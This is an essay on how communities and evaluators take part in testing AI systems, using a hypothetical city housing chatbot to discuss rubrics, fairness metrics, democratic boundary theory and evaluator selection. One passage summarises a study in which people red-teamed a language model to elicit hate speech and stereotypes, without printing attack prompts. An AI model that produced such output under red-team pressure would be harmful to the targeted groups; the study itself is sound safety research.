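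Agreement of 78% to 88% sounds respectable, but GPT-4o did better than a judge who failed everything only on the guide cane. It passed 17% of the racing boats when none met the rubric. Single items reveal more. GPT-4o agreed with the workshop leader on 98% of images about whether a cane was white, but it recognised only 11% of the deformed canes. On whether the braille was valid, they agreed 39% of the time. The researchers did not try to improve GPT-4o's performance, and it is now an old model. (A later section covers AI models in place of human evaluators.)

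The second researcher's low agreement on the cane had a different cause, which was unclear wording in the rubric. For example, the rubric asks for white "sections", which the second researcher took to mean at least two, while the workshop leader had meant any white at all. Clearer wording would fix that. The saree problem was harder to fix. Its rubric forbids "heavy embellishments", and the second researcher accepted no embellishments, but the workshop leader remembered that participants had been happy with patterns woven into the gold border. The rubric had left out that part of the definition. A city that hands its rubric to outside evaluators should therefore include example replies and the tenants' reasons.

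### Lay people choosing measures of fairness

In these workshops, the researchers built the instrument after participants had supplied the definition. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) gave people without AI training a say in both. Its participants examined a model that rates loan applicants as good or bad credit from 20 features, such as age, savings and whether they have a telephone. They chose the features on which the model should not discriminate, a metric for each, and a threshold for how much unfairness they would accept. The analysis covers 26 people.

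Specialists who use the same data usually check age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. The participants chose about six features each, and together they chose 19 of the 20. They chose gender and foreign worker status most often, with 21 participants choosing each. Fifteen chose the telephone, which one of them called "just nonsense" as a basis for a credit rating.

Participants also differed from specialists in their choice of metrics. None chose demographic parity, one of the most common metrics, which requires each group to get good ratings at the same rate. The most popular was counterfactual fairness, which requires a person's rating to stay the same if only one feature, such as age, changes. Participants chose it for 31 of their 128 pairings of a feature with a metric. For another 28, they made up their own metrics, mostly by combining existing ones. Twenty of the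 26 participants used different metrics for different features.

The participants set stricter thresholds than specialists, who often allow deviations of 10% or 20%. They would accept an average deviation of 6% for counterfactual fairness on age, and less for several other common pairings of metric and attribute. But 6% means different things under different metrics, and the participants gave up nothing by being strict. Some first demanded perfect fairness, then relaxed their demands when they thought about what was feasible.

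The study's definition of fairness also excluded people. Luo and colleagues set out to measure fair outcomes, and they left four of their 30 recruits out of the analysis because those four cared instead about whether the model based its decisions on people's ability to repay. In a follow-up, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people what fairness meant to them before introducing the metrics. These participants produced 47 criteria. The most common kind, with 18 criteria from 12 people, concerned how the model reaches its decisions, which is the kind of concern the earlier study had left out. One participant wanted credit history and savings to count, with credit history outweighing everything else, and wanted gender and age to have no influence.

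These results support the idea that non-experts can help define a value, and suggest that they can also help with the instrument. But the participants needed a lot of support. In the earlier study, each session was one-to-one with a researcher and lasted nearly two hours, and nine participants said the metrics took considerable time and effort to understand. All but one of the 30 recruits had a university degree. In the follow-up, researchers had to write code on the spot for criteria that the software could not express. A tenants' meeting with only one official to help would probably achieve less.

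### Pupils who questioned the categories

People can also join the debate after a test exists. Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter The Chat*, worked with four pupils in an eighth-grade mathematics class in the United States. GPT-5.1 had labelled each sentence of the pupils' recorded conversations, using categories that researchers and educators had developed. The pupils then reviewed the labels on their own words, accepting most but objecting to some.

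A girl the study calls Ximena said "Math pisses me off" while working on a problem, and GPT-5.1 labelled this "off-task". She replied that she had been talking about maths, "but not in a good way". A boy, Diego, counted "Sixty. Seventy." aloud, and GPT-5.1 labelled it a "claim". He said that a claim means saying something is the answer. He had also told a classmate that he felt the answer was 28. GPT-5.1 labelled that a "claim" too, but Diego said he was only guessing and asked, "There's no guess?", as the categories didn't include one.

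The four levels help sort out these objections. Counting aloud did not fit the researchers' definition of a claim, so GPT-5.1 had misapplied it. The guess did fit, since the definition included conjectures, so Diego was asking for a new category. Ximena wanted a broader idea of what counts as working on mathematics. Pupils have a reason to dislike being called off-task, so her objection alone does not show that the label was wrong. But a teacher who relied on the label would think she had stopped working when she was in the middle of a problem.

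The researchers had already tightened the definitions, which raised GPT-5.1's agreement with adult experts on "claim" from 0.65 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even perfect agreement could not have revealed that a category for guesses was missing, because the adults used the same categories.

The pupils made good points about the definitions, but they did so after seeing the labels on sentences they remembered saying. This complicates the claim that separating definition from measurement opens the debate. A tenant may find little to disagree with in an abstract definition of respect until she sees that the remark about her determination scored 4 out of 4. Wallach and colleagues do expect testers to go back and forth between the levels. For non-experts, returning to the definition after seeing scores may be the most useful part, so the officials should show tenants some scored replies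 before settling the definition.

### Letting a model write the first draft

Systematisation takes time, which is one reason testers skip it. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, had OpenAI's o3 draft definitions of hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. They tried a single prompt and a more elaborate method, in which one AI agent summarised the literature, others played a panel of experts, and others drafted and criticised the definition. The drafts consisted of patterns with blanks, such as text that refers to [a group] and expresses [a kind of hate], and a list of options for each blank.

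Two experts, who also co-wrote the study, took one concept each and spent about 15 hours scoring the drafts from 1 to 5. For clarity, the single prompt scored 4 on empathy and the elaborate method scored 1. Both scored 1 on hate-based rhetoric. The elaborate method's advantage was that it left a record of its reasoning for people to inspect. The drafts' main fault was inconsistency. For example, one definition of a target group named characteristics that were missing from the list of options. Another draft recognised emotional support by phrases such as "here for you". Evaluators could count these easily, but a chatbot could earn a high score just by repeating them.

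A tester's choice of definition affects how texts are labelled. Agarwal and colleagues labelled the same texts under different definitions and measured how well the labels from one definition predicted those from another, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction). The scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.505 for hate-based rhetoric and from 0.124 to 0.317 for empathy.

Agarwal and colleagues present the drafts as starting points, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that communities could save time by correcting a rubric that a model has written. But people may correct what is on the page and overlook what is missing. A blind reader of GPT-4o's rubric for the cane might delete the red band but not think to add the straight handle. Diego did notice a gap, but he was explaining his own words in answer to a direct question. The simulated experts do not guard against this problem, since Agarwal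 and colleagues say that simulated experts cannot replace real experts or affected communities. The officials would do better to collect the tenants' criteria first and then use a model's draft to look for anything the tenants forgot.

### Who decides, and what a checklist leaves out

The four levels can show that two people disagree about a definition, but not whose definition to use. In the study of images, the researchers settled this by dropping any item on which participants strongly disagreed, so the rubric for the guide cane doesn't mention red tape. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may reproduce dominant views. Leaving out the tape is also a choice, and deafblind people may care a good deal whether a picture of a cane includes their signal.

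Luo and colleagues discuss three options for the credit ratings: adopting the most popular choices, having people negotiate, which may end in deadlock, and trying to satisfy everyone at once. Each gives some people's views more weight than others'. For example, if most tenants are not disabled, choosing the most popular definition of respect could favour courtesy over equal treatment. The housing officials could report a score under each definition. If they need a single definition, a named person should choose it and publish the reasons before anyone scores a reply. Otherwise, the city may be tempted to pick the definition that gives the chatbot the best score.

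Turning a definition into a checklist loses something, even when people agree on the definition. Johnson and colleagues compared their rubrics with the participants' overall verdicts on the 84 workshop images. The two matched for more than 80% of the images, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the rubrics came from the same discussions. Most participants accepted eight of the 16 saree images, but only five met every item. For the racing boat, the figures were four and one. Some of the difference arose because the researchers counted "needs improvement" as acceptance. People can also overlook a small flaw in a good picture, but under this rubric any unmet item counted against the image. One cane image met every item but did not win majority acceptance.

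The final rubric also leaves out a preference of the blind participants. Braille notetakers may have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, and the rubric accepts both. The participants consistently preferred pictures with a braille keyboard, which put more emphasis on touch and fitted their campaign for public investment in accessible technology.

A checklist does show developers what to fix. One image model, GPT Image-1, failed on the mridangam mainly because it added decorative patterns to the drum, while the images from the other models all lacked the black disc. A single overall rating would not have shown this difference. The officials can get both kinds of information by asking evaluators for an overall judgement of each reply before showing them the checklist. If a reply meets every item and tenants still find it disrespectful, the officials should ask them what the checklist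 missed.

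## Deciding who takes part and in what capacity

The officials want to test for respect "as disabled tenants in this city judge it", so they must decide which tenants to ask and whether anyone else should have a say. They must also decide what the answers are for, because that may change who should be asked. A tenant who scores replies might be helping staff apply the city's own standard, telling staff something they don't know, or making a decision that staff must follow.

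### Everyone with a stake

Democratic theorists face a similar question, which they call the boundary problem: who should have a right to take part in which decisions? Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, cites a local referendum on congestion charges in Stockholm. Only city residents could vote, but many people thought regular commuters from the suburbs should have had a vote too.

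One popular answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have influence over the decisions that affect them. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute much of its appeal to its simplicity. If the housing officials follow the principle, they can't include only people who have used the chatbot, just as Stockholm couldn't justify its referendum merely by pointing to the city limits. A carer who can't get a wheelchair user out of the building has a stake in whether the chatbot gets the lift repaired. The chatbot also affects the blind tenant who gave up on it, especially if the city has closed its telephone line to save money, and somebody who will rent a flat in the city next year.

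The principle needs a theory of which effects count. Arrhenius suggests that a decision "relevantly" affects people if its possible outcomes would leave them better or worse off in ways important enough to give them a say, and that their influence should grow with their stake. Being upset is not enough to give you a say, so even if your neighbour's choice of books disgusts you and makes you miserable, you shouldn't have any power over what your neighbour reads. Similarly, a resident who hates that the chatbot answers in Spanish has no claim to score its Spanish replies, but as a taxpayer may have a claim to influence what the city spends on the chatbot.

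The philosopher Robert Goodin interprets the principle far more broadly. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he argues that it becomes incoherent unless it covers everyone who would probably be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda. Whom a decision affects depends on which options are open, and that depends on who is deciding. If the officials ask only the chatbot's current users how to improve it, perhaps nobody will propose spending the money on a housing adviser instead, and the people an adviser would have helped will never be counted among those affected.

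Goodin accepts that this reading would ideally give everyone in the world a vote on everything. He thinks including too many people does no harm, since people with no interest in a question will vote at random and cancel each other out. This assumes that people vote purely on their interests. Evaluators instead score how a reply strikes them, and the impressions of unaffected people can all lean the same way, so including too many people in a test can do as much harm as including too few. In the study by Phutane and colleagues, for example, adding more non-disabled people would have lowered the average score for ableist comments even further.

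*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one but argues that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries. That seems right if the officials want to use the principle to draw up a list of names. It is less of a problem if they use it to criticise a list they already have. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, defends the principle in this second role, as an ideal for comparing procedures rather than a procedure in itself. A panel that includes non-users and carers is closer to the ideal than one that doesn't, even if nobody can say exactly who is affected.

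The political theorist Frederick Whelan raised a more worrying objection in 1983. Before the affected people can decide anything, somebody must decide who is affected. If that decision has to be democratic too, then the people it affects must make it, and so on without end. Arrhenius replies that deciding who is affected doesn't require a vote. He argues that the answer depends on people's interests and what the original decision would do to them, and that we should settle it by weighing evidence and arguments. This stops the regress, but somebody still has to do the weighing. In the housing test it will be the officials, who have an interest in a short list of sympathetic people. They could reduce this problem by publishing the list with their reasons before the test begins, so that people they have left out can object.

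Some affected people can't take part because they don't exist yet. Goodin calls these future people "ontologically disenfranchised" and considers guardians who would speak for them, as parents do for young children. Guardians need to know what the people they represent would want, and to care. Both get harder the further in the future those people live, so Goodin doubts that guardianship would work for people living 300 years from now and prefers laws that set out duties towards them. Next year's tenants are much easier to represent, because somebody who moved into a city flat last month could speak for them fairly well.

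*Defining the demos* objects that democracy is about people acting, so only those who can act should have a vote. It argues that concern for everyone else should limit what the voters may do. The officials could use both ideas by inviting a recent arrival to score replies and adopting a rule that a high score never excuses a chatbot that talks tenants out of valid complaints.

A narrower alternative, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to the people the law binds. A chatbot that only offers information binds nobody, so the principle would give no one a say in it unless the city made the chatbot the compulsory route for complaints. Even then, the principle would leave out the carer. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude in *Enfranchising all subjected* that the principle has serious difficulties of its own and needs the all-affected principle to supplement it.

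### Those whom officials are likely to notice

Busy officials may invite whoever comes to mind instead of consulting a principle. Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997) try to explain who those people are in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, which is about company managers. Salience is the priority that managers give to competing claims, and it depends on three attributes that they see in a stakeholder. Power is the ability to make an organisation do what it otherwise wouldn't, through force, money or reputation. Legitimacy means that people generally regard the claim as proper. Urgency means that the claim is important to the stakeholder and can't wait.

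The more of these attributes somebody has, the more attention managers will give them. Mitchell and colleagues name each combination, and the most useful here is the dependent stakeholder, who has a legitimate and urgent claim but no power. Dependent stakeholders need someone more powerful to take up their cause. The two approaches might apply to the chatbot as follows.

| Person or group | Stake in the chatbot | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency |
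|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords' association | Money, and fewer or more complaints | High | Yes | During a dispute |
| Tenant using the chatbot to fight an eviction | Possibly her home | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Blind tenant who gave up on the chatbot | Access to any help at all | Low | Yes | If she has a problem now |
| Carer of a wheelchair user | Whether repairs happen | Low | Yes, if officials think of it | While the lift is broken |
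| Somebody who will rent next year | The service they will inherit | None | Yes | No |

The landlords' association will get a meeting. It has a claim under the all-affected principle, but a smaller one than the tenant who may lose her home. Next year's tenant also has a claim, though almost nobody in the office will notice it. The salience model therefore predicts well whom the officials will overlook, but it is a poor guide to whom they should invite. One remedy it suggests is for a disability organisation or a tenants' union to present the blind tenant's complaint, so that she benefits from that group's power.

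The table still leaves out people who helped to make the chatbot. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) draws attention to people who influence AI systems without any direct agreement to do so, such as those whose posts end up in training data. Some have protested, including the volunteer Reddit moderators who closed more than 8,000 forums to the public over the company's dealings with AI firms. If the city trained its chatbot on old emails to the housing office, the people who wrote them, including those who have since moved away, have an interest in what it does with their words.

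Ajmani and colleagues also ask whether everyone becomes a stakeholder once an AI system is open to the public. They note criticism that such a broad category can neglect marginalisation. In the chatbot example, the officials could declare the whole city affected and draw names from the electoral roll. This would formally satisfy the all-affected principle, but the officials would still hear mostly from people who have never made a request to a landlord. Arrhenius's proviso that people's influence should grow with their stake prevents this.

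### Whom each way of asking misses

Even with a good list of affected people, the officials need a way to reach them. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), an account of a Berkeley workshop on public feedback about AI, distinguishes users, study participants, poll respondents and people who choose to report a problem. Each of these groups also reflects a way of gathering opinions, and each way leaves some people out.

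Usage logs show how people behave when they are not performing for a researcher. But they contain only the conversation, so the city would not learn why a tenant asked about repairs or whether the repair ever happened. They also leave out people who never used the chatbot, and those people may have different opinions. At the workshop, the computer scientist Emma Pierson showed polls in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. If tenants are divided in the same way, the logs will make the chatbot look more welcome than it is.

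A study lets the officials ask follow-up questions, but the setting is artificial. Its results also depend on who accepts the invitation. Dai reports that a typical academic study offers up to 10 dollars an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states, and that nobody at the workshop was sure how this affects who takes part. A tenant with two jobs, or one who pays a carer by the hour, is probably less likely to accept. Recruiting through an online platform would also exclude the blind tenant if the platform doesn't work with her screen reader, and the officials might never find out.

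Polls can reach people who have never used the chatbot. Dai thinks they are good for rough judgements, especially for finding out that something is wrong, but advises against reading more than one significant figure into the results. Pollsters, like researchers, have difficulty with people who don't respond. Even a perfect sample of the city would include few wheelchair users, and even fewer who had asked the city about a lift.

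When anyone can submit a complaint, the people who come forward also choose what is examined. A tenant could report the remark about her determination even if no official had thought to test for it. But she has to notice that something went wrong, know that she can report it, and believe that reporting it is worth the trouble. If the chatbot politely persuades tenants that they have no case, they will not complain about it, because they will believe what it told them. Open reporting also favours people who have time and are organised, such as the members of a landlords' association.

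No combination of these methods reaches everyone, but each misses different people. The officials could use reports to find problems, a poll to learn who avoids the chatbot, and a study to ask tenants about replies taken from the logs. Somebody will probably still have to telephone the blind tenant to reach her.

### What a representative panel represents

Organisers often say that their evaluators are "representative", which can mean several things. In statistics, a representative sample has roughly the same make-up as the population. In politics, a representative speaks or acts for other people, who ideally have some control over what is said in their name. In discussions of AI, a complaint about representation may instead be about how a system portrays a group. A city's panel could therefore match its population without anyone having authorised it to speak for tenants, and the chatbot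 it tests could still portray disabled people as heroes.

Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, advise anyone who claims that a test is representative to state what and whom it represents. They write that "what is represented is what is valued", and compare representation to compressing a photograph of deep space. If an algorithm shrinks the file by blurring the darkness between galaxies, the picture is still good for someone who studies galaxies but useless to someone who studies the darkness.

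Bergman and colleagues give the example of a system for detecting hate speech in Portuguese, which has to work wherever people speak the language. The word "bicha" is a slur in Brazil but means a queue in Portugal. If a tester takes a random sample of Portuguese text from the internet, most of it will be Brazilian, because Brazil has the most speakers, and much of it will come from people wealthy enough to be online. A system could therefore perform badly in Portugal, Angola or Mozambique and still get a high overall score. Random samples work well for estimating what a population thinks on average, but to find out where a system fails, Bergman and colleagues recommend deciding which differences between groups matter for the system's task and collecting enough examples from each group, whatever its size.

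A review of 32 dataset and benchmark papers from NeurIPS 2022, a large AI conference, found that about a third built on or combined existing datasets and nearly a third collected data from the web. An eighth made claims about representation, and a quarter made claims about diversity.

The same reasoning applies to the people who score replies. Suppose one tenant in fifty uses a wheelchair, and the officials draw fifty tenants at random. There is a 36% chance that the panel will include no wheelchair users, and if it includes only one, that person's score will have little effect on the average. (The next section covers how many members of a small group a test needs.) The officials should also consider who the evaluators are separately from what the conversations cover. A set of test questions may include every sort of disability while everyone who scores the answers is non-disabled, or disabled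 evaluators may score only replies unrelated to disability, such as those about ordinary parking permits.

Even a perfect sample only gives the officials better information. Bergman and colleagues call this the instrumental value of representation, and distinguish it from the value of including and empowering the affected communities for its own sake. However varied the tenants on the panel are, they may still have no influence over what the city does with their scores.

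### What official rules ask for

Official rules mostly leave organisations to choose whom to consult. In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. Its Measure 1.3 calls for involving independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, in regular assessments. It also calls for consulting outside specialists, users and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organisation that tolerates a lot of risk can decide that it need not consult anybody. The wording is still useful because it lists affected communities separately from users. A city that has surveyed only its chatbot's users has therefore not done everything the measure describes.

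Article 27 of the EU's AI Act is legally binding, but it has less to do with consultation. It requires some organisations to assess a high-risk AI system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement mainly covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must name the categories of people the system is likely to affect in that setting, describe the specific risks to them, and explain what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The organisation must then notify the market surveillance authority.

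The Act only encourages organisations to involve representatives of the affected groups, independent experts and civil society bodies. A recital says that organisations "could" involve them. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, and they have no binding force of their own. An official could therefore comply by listing "disabled tenants" as an affected group and guessing at the risks to them, without consulting any of them.

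The Act as adopted in 2024 made Article 27 apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this sort of high-risk system to December 2027 at the latest, so the date may have changed, and organisations can check it in the current consolidated text. The article probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that only explains tenants' rights, because that isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but it probably would cover a system that decided who qualifies for housing assistance. Neither the American framework nor the European article helps much with the carer or next year's tenant, though both give someone inside the organisation a reason to ask about them.

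### Copying a judgement, giving evidence or deciding

Once the officials have found their evaluators, they need to decide how much weight the scores carry. For example, if disabled tenants call a reply disrespectful but the head of housing finds it charming, the officials need to decide whether the head of housing can ignore the tenants.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three capacities in which evaluators can take part. Coyne is writing about training, where developers use people's judgements of a model's outputs to adjust its behaviour, and argues that developers rarely make clear what those judgements are supposed to be. In the extension model, evaluators apply the designers' own judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. In the evidence model, they give the designers information the designers lack. In the authority model, they have a right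 to settle the question, within limits, because of who they are.

On the first model, the head of housing can overrule the tenants, since their only job was to predict what the city would say. On the second, the tenants' verdict is evidence, so ignoring it would be irrational, but other evidence could outweigh it. On the third, the head of housing has a reason to act on their verdict even if still convinced they are wrong.

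Coyne finds examples of all three in published work. The researchers who trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models in 2022 wrote that they were aligning the models to their own preferences, and they marked down applicants for labelling work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne classes this as extension. In a project the same year, Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and relied partly on the wisdom of the crowd, which Coyne classes as evidence. A method called jury learning models each person who labelled the data and lets its user choose which groups decide, and in what proportions. Coyne classes this as authority because the method's inventors say that no system can please everyone and that somebody has to choose.

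The models would lead to different arrangements in a test of the housing chatbot. Evidence has two rows because evidence about a fact requires different people from evidence about a community's opinions.

| What evaluators do | Selection | Question to ask | Validation | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the officials' judgement | People who score practice replies as the officials do | "Which score best fits the city's policy?" | Compare scores with the officials' own | One verdict per reply is usually enough |
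| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | "Given what you know, would this reply mislead a tenant?" | Check whether evaluators agree | One verdict per reply is usually enough |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would disabled tenants here find this disrespectful?" | Don't expect agreement or a match with the officials | Report the share who hold each view |
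| Exercise authority | A random and representative group | "Should the city let the chatbot send this?" | Don't expect agreement or a match with the officials | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a common starting point |

The participation models need some adjustment when they move from training to testing. Training an AI model on people's rankings changes its behaviour more or less automatically, but a test score changes nothing until someone acts on it. Evaluators can therefore hold authority only if the city commits beforehand to act on their verdict, for example by promising not to launch the chatbot if the panel scores it below a certain mark. Extension has a further weakness in testing. If the officials who approved the chatbot's tone also set the standard for judging it, the test can show that the chatbot departs from their wishes but not that their wishes are at fault. For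 example, a department that considers "inspiring" a compliment will train its evaluators to treat it as one.

Coyne observes that the model in Collective Constitutional AI extends the public's judgement rather than the developer's, because members of the public supplied the principles it applies. The officials could likewise extend the tenants' judgement by letting tenants settle the rubric and having staff apply it to thousands of replies, provided that they check the staff's scores against the tenants' scores rather than their own.

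### When the models get mixed up

Problems arise when organisers recruit people for one job and treat them as if they were doing another. Suppose the officials recruit disabled tenants because the tenants understand condescension better than the staff do, and then drop those whose practice scores differ from the staff's. The officials lose the people who had something to teach them, which Coyne calls self-defeat. Unclear instructions can also cause a mismatch between the job organisers intend and the one people do. If the only question on the form is "Is this reply respectful?", one tenant will give her own opinion, another will estimate what most people think, and a third will guess what the city wants. Coyne suggests that this may explain some of the low agreement between evaluators in published studies, although nobody seems to have tested it.

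The most worrying mix-up for the public is over who is responsible. The city might announce that tenants approved the chatbot, even though staff wrote the questions, screened the tenants for agreement with the department and overruled the scores they disliked. If the chatbot then humiliated someone, part of the blame would seem to fall on the tenants, who had no control. Anyone reading a claim that "the community" tested a system should ask whether the organisers could have ignored the result.

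Coyne thinks that evidence and authority can be combined, and borrows the philosopher David Estlund's example that we have reason to obey a jury both because it tends to find the truth and because the court selected it at random. But authority and extension can't be combined, because evaluators whom the officials have selected and coached to agree with them have no independent standing.

Coyne's main advice is to split the evaluation into separate questions and choose a model for each. If an answer is right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, evaluators should supply evidence about the facts, so a housing lawyer should check the eviction deadlines. If the standard is what a community thinks, as Coyne believes it is for offensiveness, evaluators should supply evidence about the community, so disabled tenants should judge whether an answer is condescending. Where reasonable people persistently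 disagree and no standard settles the question, either extension or authority may be appropriate. Coyne would leave an AI system's style to the company that owns it, partly because the company has a right to decide how its product talks, and would give politically controversial matters to a representative body.

A city has a weaker claim than a company to that first right, since it owns the chatbot on behalf of its residents. It can still choose between a formal and a chatty tone without calling an assembly. But city officials have more reason than a company would to let others decide what the chatbot may say when tenants ask whether the city should cap rents.

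### Objections to giving evaluators authority

The authority model is the most demanding, and Coyne answers three objections to it. One is that "authority" is too grand a word for people clicking on scores at a computer. Coyne replies that it means only the ability to give others somewhat binding reasons that don't depend on being right. Parents and courts have this ability, but a group with a much smaller job can have it too, without issuing commands.

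Another objection is that evaluators are asked whether an output is harmful or helpful, so their answers seem to be evidence by definition. Coyne responds that many questions are so open, and many cases so hard, that answering is closer to making a decision than to reporting a fact. A person who says which of two replies she prefers isn't necessarily providing evidence about anything else. This is convincing for preferences, but less so for a question like "Is this reply disrespectful?" A tenant who answers that question probably believes she is describing the reply, and might be surprised to learn that she was setting a rule. The officials could avoid the confusion by asking whether the chatbot should be allowed to send the reply.

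One could also object that evaluators can't have any authority over the organisers, who choose the values, write the questions, pay the evaluators and decide how to combine the scores. Coyne answers that organisations often create bodies that are independent of them, as governments do with independent agencies, and that designers can in principle keep their distance once they have set up the process. But an independent agency typically has a legal basis, a budget and members whom a minister can't dismiss for an unwelcome decision, and evaluators usually lack much of this. A panel of tenants whom the city hired for an afternoon has none of it. Coyne's reply establishes that evaluators could have authority, but an organisation that wants to give it to them has to set it out in writing first.

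### Whether harmed groups can decide without a random sample

Coyne holds that a lone evaluator has no authority just from being an evaluator. A group of evaluators can acquire authority if it is a random or representative selection of the general population. The designers probably also have to consent to be bound by the group. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" and draws on philosophers who would choose political representatives by lot.

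This is a problem for the people the test is supposed to protect. In the earlier panel of twenty, only the four disabled evaluators objected to the remark about determination. If a lottery had produced that panel, it would meet Coyne's conditions and, by majority rule, approve an insult to four of its members. Coyne writes that the authority model may call for giving some groups extra weight, and that it may be important for minorities to have some influence even when they are too few to secure it by numbers alone. But resemblance to the population can't justify giving a group more influence than its numbers warrant, so there must be another reason for doing so.

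Under Arrhenius's version of the all-affected principle, people should have influence in proportion to their stake in a decision. Disabled people are the ones harmed when a chatbot talks down to them, so they would have a claim to decide, whether or not they resemble the rest of the city. Goodin's argument also casts doubt on whether this claim needs officials' consent. Goodin holds that a democracy must protect affected people who can't vote, and that a majority acts undemocratically if it fails to do so. By the same reasoning, if an official refuses to be bound by the people the chatbot insults, they can't enforce their claim, but the refusal doesn't show that they lack one.

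A claim that belongs to a group doesn't automatically belong to whichever members of it turn up, though. If staff invite four disabled tenants they already know, those four have no better right to speak for the others than a random passer-by has to speak for the city. The officials could draw names at random from among disabled tenants, which keeps Coyne's reason for trusting a lottery but applies it to the group with the stake. Or they could turn to a disability organisation whose members elect its leaders. Coyne rests evaluators' authority on random selection partly because nobody voted for them, and that isn't true of an elected body. The organisation would still have to show that its membership includes people like the blind tenant, and it may be tired of being asked. (Tokenism and the burden on groups that are asked repeatedly come up in a later section.)

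A group whose authority comes from its stake should also have only as much authority as that stake justifies. Disabled tenants would have a strong claim to forbid replies that treat disability as a tragedy or a marvel, even if everyone else wanted them. They wouldn't have the same claim to decide whether the chatbot should be formal or chatty, or how the city divides its budget between a chatbot and a housing adviser, since other tenants and taxpayers have stakes in those decisions too. Landlords could use the same argument to demand a say over replies about rent arrears, and the officials would have to answer them by comparing what each side stands to lose, a comparison the principle requires but doesn't settle.

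Officials who want to keep the final decision can still treat disabled tenants' judgements as evidence. They don't need a lottery for this, because people who live with a disability are often better placed than outsiders to recognise what demeans them. On that question, the four low scores would count for more than the sixteen high ones. The head of housing could still decide that other considerations matter more, and the tenants should know that before they agree to take part.

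## How evaluators' backgrounds change the result

On the hypothetical panel of twenty, the four disabled evaluators took the remark about determination as an insult, and the other sixteen took it as kindness. The officials can't conclude from this alone that disability made the difference. Those four people may judge everything strictly, or may have had a recent bad experience with the housing office. To decide whom to recruit and how many, the officials need to know how much of the variation in scores comes from evaluators' backgrounds and how much from other differences between individuals.

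According to *DICES Dataset* (2023), much of the work on AI safety had neglected differences between populations, so its creators collected safety ratings of chatbot conversations from a large and demographically varied pool of people. One part of the dataset has 990 conversations, with raters living in the United States and India. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reanalysed 306 of those conversations and estimated that the odds of a rater in India calling a conversation harmful were nearly three times the odds for a rater in the United States. With only 119 raters, the true ratio could be as low as 1.4 or as high as 5.8.

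### Matching evaluators to the group under attack

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) matched evaluators to the content they judged. They had 225 people red-team a language model, which means trying to make it produce harmful output in order to find its faults. In some of the 8,360 conversations, the red teamers had instructions to draw out hate speech or stereotypes about a group defined by race, gender or both. Members of that group then judged the result, so Black women scored attacks that targeted Black women.

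The researchers treat lived experience, the knowledge a person has from belonging to a group, as a form of expertise. They likewise hired medical professionals for their expertise in judging medical answers. They also argue that the people under attack have a better claim than others to say what is offensive. This goes beyond treating those people's scores as evidence and moves towards giving them authority over the judgement.

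Two evaluators rated whether the model had broken the relevant safety rule in each conversation, using a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", and wrote down their reasons. If their scores were two or more points apart, an arbitrator, matched to the group in the same way, read both explanations and added a score and an explanation. Arbitrators mostly weighed the two arguments instead of picking a side, and the researchers kept all three scores.

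To test whether matching mattered, Weidinger and colleagues also gave some conversations to people outside the targeted group. Group members said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The paper gives two conflicting figures for outsiders, 30% in the text and 39% in a table. For hate speech, the rates were 50% for members and 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, they were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. Because the outsiders' rate was 41% for both kinds of attack, their combined rate should also be about 41%, so the overall gap is probably four to six points rather than the fifteen that the 30% figure implies. Most conversations had only members or only outsiders as evaluators, so some of the gap may also come from differences between the conversations.

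The evaluators' written reasons are more useful to the housing officials than the percentages. Members of the targeted group objected more often to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, such as the remark about determination. Outsiders were more inclined to accept a refusal or a disclaimer as sufficient, but they more often marked the model down for failing to contradict a user's prejudiced statement. Replacing outsiders with members would therefore change which replies fail as well as how many.

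Weidinger and colleagues describe the higher rate among members as greater sensitivity. It is also greater accuracy only if the members' judgement is the standard. The officials set that standard when they chose to test for respect "as disabled tenants in this city judge it", so matching evaluators to that group follows from their choice of value. A city testing whether replies followed its own style guide would not have this reason to match them.

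Matching can be difficult. Even with 313 participants, the researchers couldn't find as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they had planned. They matched only on race and gender. Matching on disability would also require deciding how closely to match, because a blind tenant may know little more than a sighted one about what wheelchair users find patronising.

### Thirty groups and a thousand images

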